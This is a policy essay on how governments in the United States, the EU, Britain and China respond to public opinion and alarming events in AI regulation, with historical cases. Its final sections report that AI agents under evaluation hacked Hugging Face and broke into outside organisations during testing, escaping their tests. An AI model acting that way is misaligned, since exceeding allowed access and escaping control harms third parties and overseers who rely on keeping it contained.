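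State governments are harder to avoid than local ones. Barkin and colleagues expect Texas to provide close to 30% of the national additions in 2028, or about 18 GW. Suppose Hinojosa stops all permits from 19 January 2027 until new laws take effect on 1 September, a little over seven months later. If the Texan projects due in 2028 were spread evenly through the year and each slipped by that long, about 11 GW would miss 2028, slightly less than a fifth of the national total.

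This is close to a worst case. Many projects will have their permits before January, partly because Abbott lifted the freeze, and others could absorb some delay. Hinojosa has told businesses that she doesn't hate data centres and wants a partnership that benefits Texans, so as governor she seems more likely to set conditions than to keep companies out. Conditions make building more expensive, but the companies are spending so much that they can probably afford them.

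Even a large shortfall in data-centre capacity would be an imprecise way to influence frontier AI, because data centres also run chatbots, store files and stream video, and companies decide which of these uses gets the computers. A developer short of capacity could keep training its most advanced model and raise prices or limit use for its customers. It would also have more reason to make its training efficient. None of the November measures that Ballotpedia describes requires a company to test a model, report an accident or delay a release.

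## The European Union, Britain and China

Under European Union (EU) law, developers of the most powerful AI models must test them for serious dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also make a company withdraw a model from the market, a power that no American state has. But the EU took more than five years to reach this point, and in 2026 it postponed other parts of the same law. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, yet its government still hasn't proposed them. China has no competitive elections, but some of its AI rules followed public complaints.

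### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

| Step | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament agrees its position | June 2023 | 26 |
| Parliament and governments reach a deal | December 2023 | 32 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on certain uses of AI apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
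| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |

California took 23 months to get from its first frontier AI bill to a law in force. The EU took 39 months, then phased in its rules over several more years to give companies and regulators time to prepare.

The original proposal barely covered general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It regulated AI according to its use, and a general-purpose model has no single use. The heaviest duties fell on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. EU governments began discussing this gap in late 2021, and their common position of 6 December 2022 included some duties for general-purpose systems. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, so public reaction to chatbots can't have started the discussion. It probably did make the rules stricter, because the European Parliament voted for much more detailed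 duties in June 2023.

Companies lobbied at every stage. In 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 public consultation, both businesses and other organisations supported mandatory rules, but businesses wanted looser ones, especially in countries with strong AI industries. In 2022 OpenAI argued to EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk, Billy Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). After the Parliament's vote, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for laxer rules.

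The most serious challenge came in November 2023, when the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany hoped that their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, could compete with the American companies.

Under the compromise that December, developers of general-purpose models have to document them and publish a summary of their training data, with lighter duties for open models. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" have to test them for safety, reduce their risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The three governments failed to keep the rules voluntary, but the strictest duties apply to few companies, most of them American.

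Biased pluralism can partly explain this result, since European business was not united. Many companies build products on other firms' models. If the law had put no duties on the developers of those models, these companies would have been responsible for risks they could neither see nor fix.

The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of California's SB 53. The Commission has not yet used these powers against a frontier developer, though it has made inquiries about OpenAI and Anthropic.

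### Whether the European Parliament followed the public

Roll-call votes by members of the European Parliament had no discernible link to differences in public opinion on AI. The best predictor of a member's vote was national party. Members of smaller parties did seem to follow opinion more closely, perhaps because small parties have more to fear from losing a few voters. But this was the only positive result among several tests, so it could be luck.

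The Parliament may still have followed public opinion, despite the lack of a link between opinion and members' votes. If majorities everywhere want rules and most members vote for them, votes will match what most people want but vary little with the level of public support. Members approved the final Act by 523 votes to 46, and the available evidence on European opinion suggests that most people would have agreed with them.

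*Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, reports an April 2025 survey of 6,961 people in six countries, of which only Denmark and the Netherlands are in the EU. In all six, people generally did not want technology companies to be free to develop AI without government restrictions. They wanted governments to decide when AI is safe, and they wanted the right to complain if AI violated their rights.

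However, respondents preferred to regulate only high-risk systems, and many were ambivalent about how governments should regulate AI. Two small, rich northern countries cannot represent all 27 EU members, and the survey did not ask about delaying any part of the AI Act. The result is still awkward for the EU's leaders, because the rules they later postponed are the ones for high-risk systems.

### The Digital Omnibus

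By 2025 the Commission had become more worried about Europe's competitiveness. It had already decided to abandon a separate proposal to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. AlgoSoc attributes the change partly to pressure from the Trump administration and large technology companies, and partly to France and Germany, which wanted more business-friendly policy.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) describes it as part of an effort to "boost Europe's competitiveness". The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Legislators took eight months to postpone the rules, compared with more than three years to write them.

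The final version also bans "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The same people negotiated both measures to the same deadline, so comparing them avoids many of the differences between countries and parliaments.

| | Rules for high-risk systems | Ban on nudification apps |
|---|---|---|
| What the Omnibus did | Postponed them | Created it |
| In the Commission's proposal | Yes | No |
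| Application date | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery | 2 December 2026 |

The postponed rules cover AI used in education, employment, essential services, policing, border control and other areas where a mistake can seriously harm someone. The Commission had proposed that they start once technical standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible. Members of the Parliament preferred fixed dates because these would be more predictable, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The fixed dates gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed, up to 16 months.

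Around New Year 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and girls in photographs posted on Musk's social network, X. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the EU's ban to the global outrage that followed.

| Step | Date | Time since early January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament proposes a ban | March 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
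| Parliament and governments reach a deal | 7 May 2026 | 4 months |
| The Omnibus enters into force | 27 July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| The ban applies | 2 December 2026 | 11 months |

America's Take It Down Act, which covers some of the same images, took 23 months from its first introduction to full effect. The EU had the advantage of a bill, the Omnibus, that was already in progress and had to pass by August. Otherwise, the Commission would have had to draft a new proposal and find time for it.

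The EU also looks faster because its response is timed from the Grok case. In September 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nudes of more than 20 girls, and the case made headlines across Europe. The ban began to apply more than three years later. A 2024 EU directive requires governments to criminalize sharing such images, but they have until June 2027 to comply, and it targets the people who share the images rather than the apps.

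The ban covers any AI system sold for this purpose, and any sold without reasonable measures to prevent such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). General-purpose image generators such as Grok therefore need safeguards too. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU a day after the ban took effect. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but regulators may find it hard to enforce it against anonymous websites run from outside Europe.

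### Whether quiet politics explains the difference

Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict both the delay to the high-risk rules and the quick ban on nudification apps. Most people can see at once why an app that makes fake nude images of schoolgirls is harmful, but few could explain what a "high-risk system" is or when its rules were due to start. An applicant rejected by faulty hiring software may never learn that a computer made the decision, so harms like this rarely cause an outcry.

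The politicians' behaviour also fit the theory. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said he was "proud that this Parliament fought for the ban", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. He described the delay as a matter of legal certainty.

The delay has at least two other possible explanations. The law firm CMS reports that technical standards were late and that some countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies can't easily follow rules before the details are settled, so even a legislature that ignored lobbyists might have granted a delay.

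That explanation is compatible with quiet politics if companies influenced how the standards were written. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half the members of the main European committee on AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. That matches Culpepper's account of expert committees, but it does not show that company experts deliberately slowed the work, and they may have been on the committee simply because they knew the subject.

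The cost to businesses could also explain the difference. The high-risk rules affect thousands of ordinary employers, banks and manufacturers, whereas the ban mainly hurts disreputable apps that few politicians would defend. xAI was a powerful exception, but its competitors already tried to block such images, so they had little to lose from the ban. Biased pluralism would predict the same two results even if the public had paid equal attention to both measures.

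The Omnibus is therefore consistent with quiet politics, but it can't be used to separate the effect of publicity from that of cost. That would require a measure that is both costly to a united industry and closely watched by the public. American votes on data centres come closer to this, and the industry lost those votes. The delay in Europe probably had several causes, and the lack of public attention made it easier for politicians to agree to it.

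### Labour's pledge in Britain

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won a large majority that July. By December 2026, 29 months later, the government had not introduced a bill to do this.

Far fewer institutions can stop a bill in Britain than in the United States, at least when the government has a large majority. The House of Lords can delay most bills but not block them indefinitely, and Britain has no president or state governors who could veto them. If a British government does not pass a law it promised, it has usually decided not to.

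Public opinion doesn't explain the decision. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that favours stronger AI regulation. In late 2025 it surveyed 1,928 adults:

| Opinion | Share |
|---|---|
| AI products should not be released until proved safe, even if this slows things down | 89% |
| It is important that AI is regulated independently | 89% |
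| Safety testing should be mandatory | 82% |
| Concerned that government will put the technology sector's needs before the public's | 84% |
| It is important to keep up with other countries on AI, even with lighter rules | 38% |

The statements are easy to agree with, and most concern AI in general, not the handful of companies in the manifesto. As in the American polls, these percentages probably exaggerate how firmly people would support a particular law. But even if a third of the supporters of mandatory testing changed their minds, 55% would still be in favour.

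Ministers have given several reasons for waiting:

- In January 2025 the prime minister at the time, Keir Starmer, said that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it.
- In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" and said she would look for specific areas that needed rules.
- In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence.
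- On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that a law might cost Britain its access to frontier models.

Kendall's objection did not really apply to the manifesto pledge, which concerned only a handful of companies. She could have introduced a bill on those companies without regulating the rest of the AI industry.

Narayan's claim was weaker still. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he said Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. In any case, the models British people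 use come mainly from the United States and China, so a ban on building them in Britain would do little to protect anyone.

Narayan made a better argument in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said that Parliament's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that this began to change when it created factory inspectors in 1833. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 specialists who test frontier models, more expertise than most governments have. In October, Narayan told Parliament that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

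Unlike the factory inspectors, who had a legal right to enter the mills, AISI depends on the companies' permission, as a House of Commons committee pointed out in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or stop a release. Labour has a majority on the committee, so its MPs are among those asking for more of what their manifesto promised.

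### The fear of losing access

Reynolds gave the most serious reason when he told the BBC that no country could pass such a law alone, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Officials reportedly fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

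The EU's experience suggests that the danger is real but smaller than Reynolds implied. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the Centre for the Governance of AI found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Moving from Britain's lack of a frontier law to the EU's, the most extensive in the world, might therefore affect about four more releases in every hundred. This probably overstates the AI Act's effect, because companies must also follow the EU's privacy and competition rules.

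Britain could still lose more than these figures suggest. The EU has more than six times as many people, so companies have a stronger reason to put up with its rules. The comparison also covers public releases but not AISI's early access, which companies could end without giving up any British customers. A short delay might matter more than it used to, because Britain now relies on the newest models to find weaknesses in government computer systems before attackers do.

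Ministers have little evidence that the public would put access first. The question in the Ada Lovelace survey closest to the choice Reynolds described was whether the government should prioritise supporting British AI companies even if that meant not using more powerful foreign products. Fewer than a quarter of people disagreed. But the question was about helping British companies, not about safety, and nobody asked them how they would feel about a worse chatbot or a weaker defence against hackers.

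Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister in 2026, hopes for an international solution. On 30 November he said that humans must always keep control of AI and that independent experts should check how developers manage the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency.

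The summit is in November 2027, more than three years after Labour won the election. The G20, which includes the United States and China, works by consensus, so any member could weaken the agreement. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported. Burnham cannot promise British voters an international agreement, though he may be right that nothing else can control the most dangerous systems.

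The British government may have found a way to regulate some AI developers without a frontier AI bill. In October it tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that was close to passing. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith argues that it would let ministers inspect foreign AI companies and make them test their models if essential services, such as energy suppliers, depended on those models. She objects that Parliament would have hardly any time to examine the amendment.

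If Smith is right, British voters could get part of what Labour promised through a technical clause that few of them have heard of. Quiet politics usually helps companies, but a government can also use a subject's obscurity to impose rules on them. The government will set the details later in secondary legislation, after consulting industry, which gives companies another chance to limit the powers.

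The government has acted much more openly on harms that voters notice. Narayan said in his October speech that he was proud to have banned the use of AI to make intimate images without consent and to have announced a social media ban for children under 16. As in Brussels, politicians took credit for measures against familiar harms while putting off or avoiding costly duties that few people follow. Few of the millions who voted for Labour can have done so because of the one-sentence pledge in its manifesto, and ministers presumably know that.

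### China without competitive elections

Chinese officials do not have to win competitive elections, but they do answer some citizens, and field experiments have tested when they respond. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to 2,103 county governments through their websites. Each request came from a supposed citizen in financial difficulty who asked about welfare payments, and the researchers randomly varied the rest of the message.

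About a third of the counties answered the basic request. The rate rose by roughly eight to ten percentage points when the writer threatened to complain to a higher level of government or to organise with others in the same position. Writers who described themselves as loyal, long-standing members of the Communist Party were no more likely than others to get an answer. Since the messages were otherwise the same, the threats must have caused the difference. Local officials seem to answer partly because they fear that unrest or a complaint could damage their careers, much as an elected politician might fear losing a seat.

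Greg Distelhorst and Yue Hou studied the "mayor's mailboxes" through which Chinese cities take requests from the public. In *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (2017), they found that officials answered about as often as their counterparts in many democracies. But in an earlier experiment, *Ingroup Bias in Official Behavior* (2014), they had found that officials were 33% less likely to help people whose names suggested they were Muslim.

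Answering a letter is much easier than changing a policy, so these experiments don't measure whether policy follows public opinion. A county official who explains how to apply for welfare is applying existing rules. Tianguang Meng, Jennifer Pan and Ping Yang studied something closer to policymaking in *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation* (2017), a survey experiment with provincial and city leaders. The leaders were willing to take suggestions from the internet into account unless they thought citizens were hostile to the state.

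The best evidence that complaints have shaped Chinese AI rules concerns food delivery. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps' algorithms set such short deadlines that riders sped and ran red lights. The article caused a public outcry. In March 2022, 18 months later, national rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. They require platforms that schedule workers by algorithm to protect those workers' pay, working hours and rest.

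According to Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), these rules began with the Communist Party's concern that news apps' algorithms were weakening its control over what people read, and officials added protections for workers later. Public anger therefore seems to have influenced what the rules contained more than whether China adopted them.

Facial recognition is a slower example. In 2019 a law professor, Guo Bing, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that required season-ticket holders to have their faces scanned. The case attracted wide sympathy. China's highest court restricted businesses' use of the technology in 2021, and since June 2025 national rules have stopped organisations from making it the only way to verify someone's identity when another method would work. A new privacy law and worries about data security contributed to these changes, as well as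 public complaints.

Chinese companies can soften rules too. In April 2023 regulators published draft rules for generative AI that would have required developers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After companies and scholars objected, the final version that July required them only to take effective steps to improve that accuracy.

Chinese public opinion is harder to judge because the government censors online discussion. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showed in 2013 that censors often tolerated criticism of officials but removed posts that might lead people to act together. Officials can thus see many individual complaints about an app or a scanner while preventing a national campaign. State media also help choose which complaints become widely known, so apparent public pressure may sometimes reflect a decision already made in Beijing.

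None of these cases concerned the dangers of frontier models. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Chinese respondents showed no statistically significant preference for safety over innovation, so public demand for rules on these dangers may be weaker in China than in the United States. Yet China already requires public chatbots that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment before launch. No American state requires this, even though most Americans want safety testing. The Chinese assessment is mainly meant to control political content, and a model that passes it could still be dangerous in other ways.

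## How fast governments act after an alarming event

China's rules on delivery apps took effect 18 months after a magazine article about the riders caused an outcry, and the EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply 11 months after the Grok scandal. Both responses were fast compared with those of American states, whose policies take about ten years to move halfway towards a change in public opinion. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm or scare that puts an issue on the political agenda. Accidents and scares involving earlier technologies give some idea of how much sooner governments act after such events, and how often the technology changes as a result.

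### How an event shortens the wait

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that policy usually changes when three "streams" come together. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes them as recognition of a problem, development of workable proposals, and the political environment, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. A disaster can reveal a problem and change the public mood within days. Drafting a good law takes much longer, so a disaster mainly helps people who already have a proposal.

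A disaster also draws public attention to an issue, which makes it harder for companies to influence laws out of public view. Once reporters are following a bill, for example, companies can't easily get a clause removed in a private meeting.

An event can make a proposal much more likely to pass and still leave it likely to fail. At the average rate implied by Caughey and Warshaw's results, a given state policy has a 6.5% chance of changing in a year, or about 1.7% in three months. Suppose an accident raises the three-month chance to 20%, after which people lose interest. The policy would still stay the same four times out of five, but the proposal would have as good a chance in those three months as it would normally have in more than three years.

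Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public alarm about a problem tends to fade once people realise how much a solution would cost them, or once a newer problem replaces it in the news.

The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* points out that events also differ in how much policy change they lead to. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less change. Birkland attributes the difference partly to the damage, which was visible in Alaska but not at Three Mile Island,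 and partly to nuclear politics, which was already highly polarised.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961. Most Americans heard little about it until 15 July 1962, when the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it. President John F. Kennedy signed a new drug law 87 days later. The law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, they could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object in time.

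Congress could move this fast because it already had a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and introduced his bill in April 1961, mainly to lower drug prices. Richard Harris describes in *The Real Voice* (1964) how administration officials, Senate aides and industry lawyers met without Kefauver in June 1962 and removed much of the bill. Kefauver's staff then gave the *Post* the story about Kelsey. In the uproar that followed, Kennedy asked for stronger safety provisions, and the Senate passed the bill 78–0.

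Kefauver's main price measure, which would have made drug companies license their patents to competitors, did not return to the bill. Thalidomide had nothing to do with prices, so it gave senators no reason to defy the industry on them. It also had little to do with whether drugs work, but the bill required companies to prove this, and the requirement looked like a safety measure.

In 1973, Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half, and he blamed the 1962 drug law. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962.

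### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. Within five weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

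The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a test ban treaty on 5 August 1963, more than nine years after the accident. They had begun negotiating in 1958, but could not agree on inspections to detect secret underground tests. In August 1962 the Americans and British offered a draft that left out underground tests, which the Soviet Union rejected. That October a second alarm, the Cuban missile crisis, frightened both sides. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to agree on a text similar to the 1962 draft.

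The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which was the public's main complaint, but it did much less to slow the development of weapons. The United States carried out more tests underground after the treaty than it had in total before it.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops began without an accident involving the crops themselves. After years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted in March 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people. The first shipments of American GM soya arrived that autumn, by which time many Europeans had stopped trusting food regulators.

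The EU stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998, about two years after the first shipments. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM crops. The governments could do this without a new law because EU rules already required approval for a GM crop, and they could refuse it. The industry was also divided, since several supermarket chains had promised to remove GM ingredients from their own products.

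This de facto moratorium lasted until 2004, and European farmers still grow very few GM crops. Public opposition changed where the technology developed more than whether it developed at all. Farmers in North and South America grow GM crops on a huge scale, and Europe imports GM soya for animal feed.

### Fukushima and Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's centre-left government passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition weakened it in late 2010 by letting reactors run for an average of 12 more years. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Merkel suspended the extension three days later, and her government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down.

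After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, German Chancellor Angela Merkel had a state election to worry about. On 27 March her party lost Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, and the Greens went on to lead the state government. On 30 June, less than four months after the accident, the German parliament voted 513–79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis.

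Germany's response to Fukushima is the clearest case here of incumbents adapting to public opinion. Merkel changed policy without first losing a national election, and her new policy was close to the law she had weakened a few months earlier. But after the same accident, Britain kept its plans for new reactors, and France kept most of its electricity nuclear. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement long before Fukushima, so the accident probably brought forward a decision that much of the country already wanted.

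### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Polls typically found about 70% of Americans in favour. As many as a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that had it on the ballot.

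Americans who wanted a nuclear freeze never got one. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weaker one in May 1983, which the Senate voted down. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Most people who wanted a freeze evidently did not vote for president on that basis, and the state ballot measures could not bind the federal government.

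The movement may still have had some influence. Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest helped push American presidents, including Reagan, into arms talks. In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles. The treaty went further than a freeze would have for those weapons. But many historians give Gorbachev more of the credit.

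| Case | Start | Main decision | Time | Was a proposal ready? | What happened to the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | July 1962 | US drug law, October 1962 | 3 months | Yes, a bill from 1961 | Companies had to prove that drugs worked |
| Castle Bravo | March 1954 | Test ban treaty, August 1963 | 9 years 5 months | Not until 1962 | Testing moved underground |
| GM crops | Autumn 1996 | EU moratorium declared, June 1999 | Over 2½ years | No new law needed | Stalled in Europe, spread elsewhere |
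| *Exxon Valdez* | March 1989 | US oil-spill law, August 1990 | 17 months | Yes, after 14 years of debate | New tankers needed double hulls |
| Fukushima | March 2011 | German vote, June 2011 | Under 4 months | Yes, the 2002 law | Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 |
| Nuclear freeze | 1980 | None | Never | Yes | Production of weapons continued |

The two quickest decisions came from governments that had a text ready and could act without another country's consent. Both nuclear-weapons campaigns needed the Soviet Union to agree, and neither got what it originally asked for. A government that wants AI companies to run safety tests can act alone, as Congress did with drug regulation. Limits on how powerful AI models become may be more like the test ban, if the government will not accept them unless China does too.

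### Why famous cases mislead

People remember thalidomide partly because a law followed. Suppose 20 of 100 alarming events lead to major laws, and historians later write about 80% of those 20 and 10% of the other 80. They will discuss 16 events that led to major laws and 8 that didn't. A reader would think that two-thirds of alarming events lead to major laws, when only one in five does.

Some forgotten failures to act happened when conditions looked favourable. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, about 90% of Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. Senators had a proposal ready, but the following April it won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The opponents were a small minority, but they cared more and were better organised.

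In September 2017 the credit agency Equifax disclosed that hackers had stolen personal data on more than 140 million Americans. Five years later, Congress had still not passed a general law on data privacy. The Equifax case may be a better guide to AI than thalidomide, because most victims of the breach could not see or feel the harm.

The start date also affects how quick a case looks. The drug law took almost three years if counted from Kefauver's first hearing, and counting from the first reports of birth defects in Germany would give yet another figure.

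### The responses to the Hugging Face break-in

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents under evaluation in July 2026 coordinated a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days. The table counts from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the hack.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Time since disclosure |
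|---|---|---|
| Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its evidence | Early August | 2 weeks |
| Alabama announces a subpoena to OpenAI | 24 August | 5 weeks |
| The United States and China announce an AI dialogue | 25–26 September | 9 weeks |
| The European Commission reveals that it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic | 14 October | 12 weeks |
| The midterm elections arrive without a federal safety law | 3 November | 15 weeks |
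| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 17 weeks |

State attorneys general were the quickest. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a group of 15. According to Lena Park of the news site Forkast, all 15 were Republicans, and they wrote to OpenAI on the same day that the White House was seeking voluntary cooperation. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, described the goal as transparency and accountability. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's Office went further and announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

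California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the Hugging Face hack and has now sued OpenAI, calling the hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). His lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and that developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards is a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta called the hack one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

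The public-nuisance claim relies on a much older kind of law than SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Ten days after the disclosure, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. The law treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

Bonta used older law to sue within four months, but a result could take far longer. California cities and counties used the same public-nuisance argument against makers of lead paint in a case that began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. If Bonta's case took as long, the models at issue would be obsolete long before it ended. He could win sooner if a judge grants a temporary order or OpenAI settles.

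### The European Commission's questions

The Commission's questions cover the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure on 31 July that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiry. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's AI Office sent the questions because it found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

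Both companies have answered two rounds of questions from the Commission, and the second replies arrived on 24 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 短新聞 in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (2026). In the second round, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies were changing their risk assessments. It has refused to publish the number of incidents.

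Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). They would then begin about five or six months after OpenAI's disclosure. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The Commission may not have the power to punish either company for these incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers agents that escape from a test, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks it clearly doesn't. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply once a model has escaped and affected the EU market, and that this one did because Hugging Face has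 European customers. The official's argument seems reasonable, but companies could fight it in court for years.

The EU was also lucky with its timing, because the Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August, as already scheduled, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The break-in gave officials a reason to use that power.

### The talks between the United States and China

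On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI. It also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments had not made clear what would count as an incident or what they would have to tell each other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

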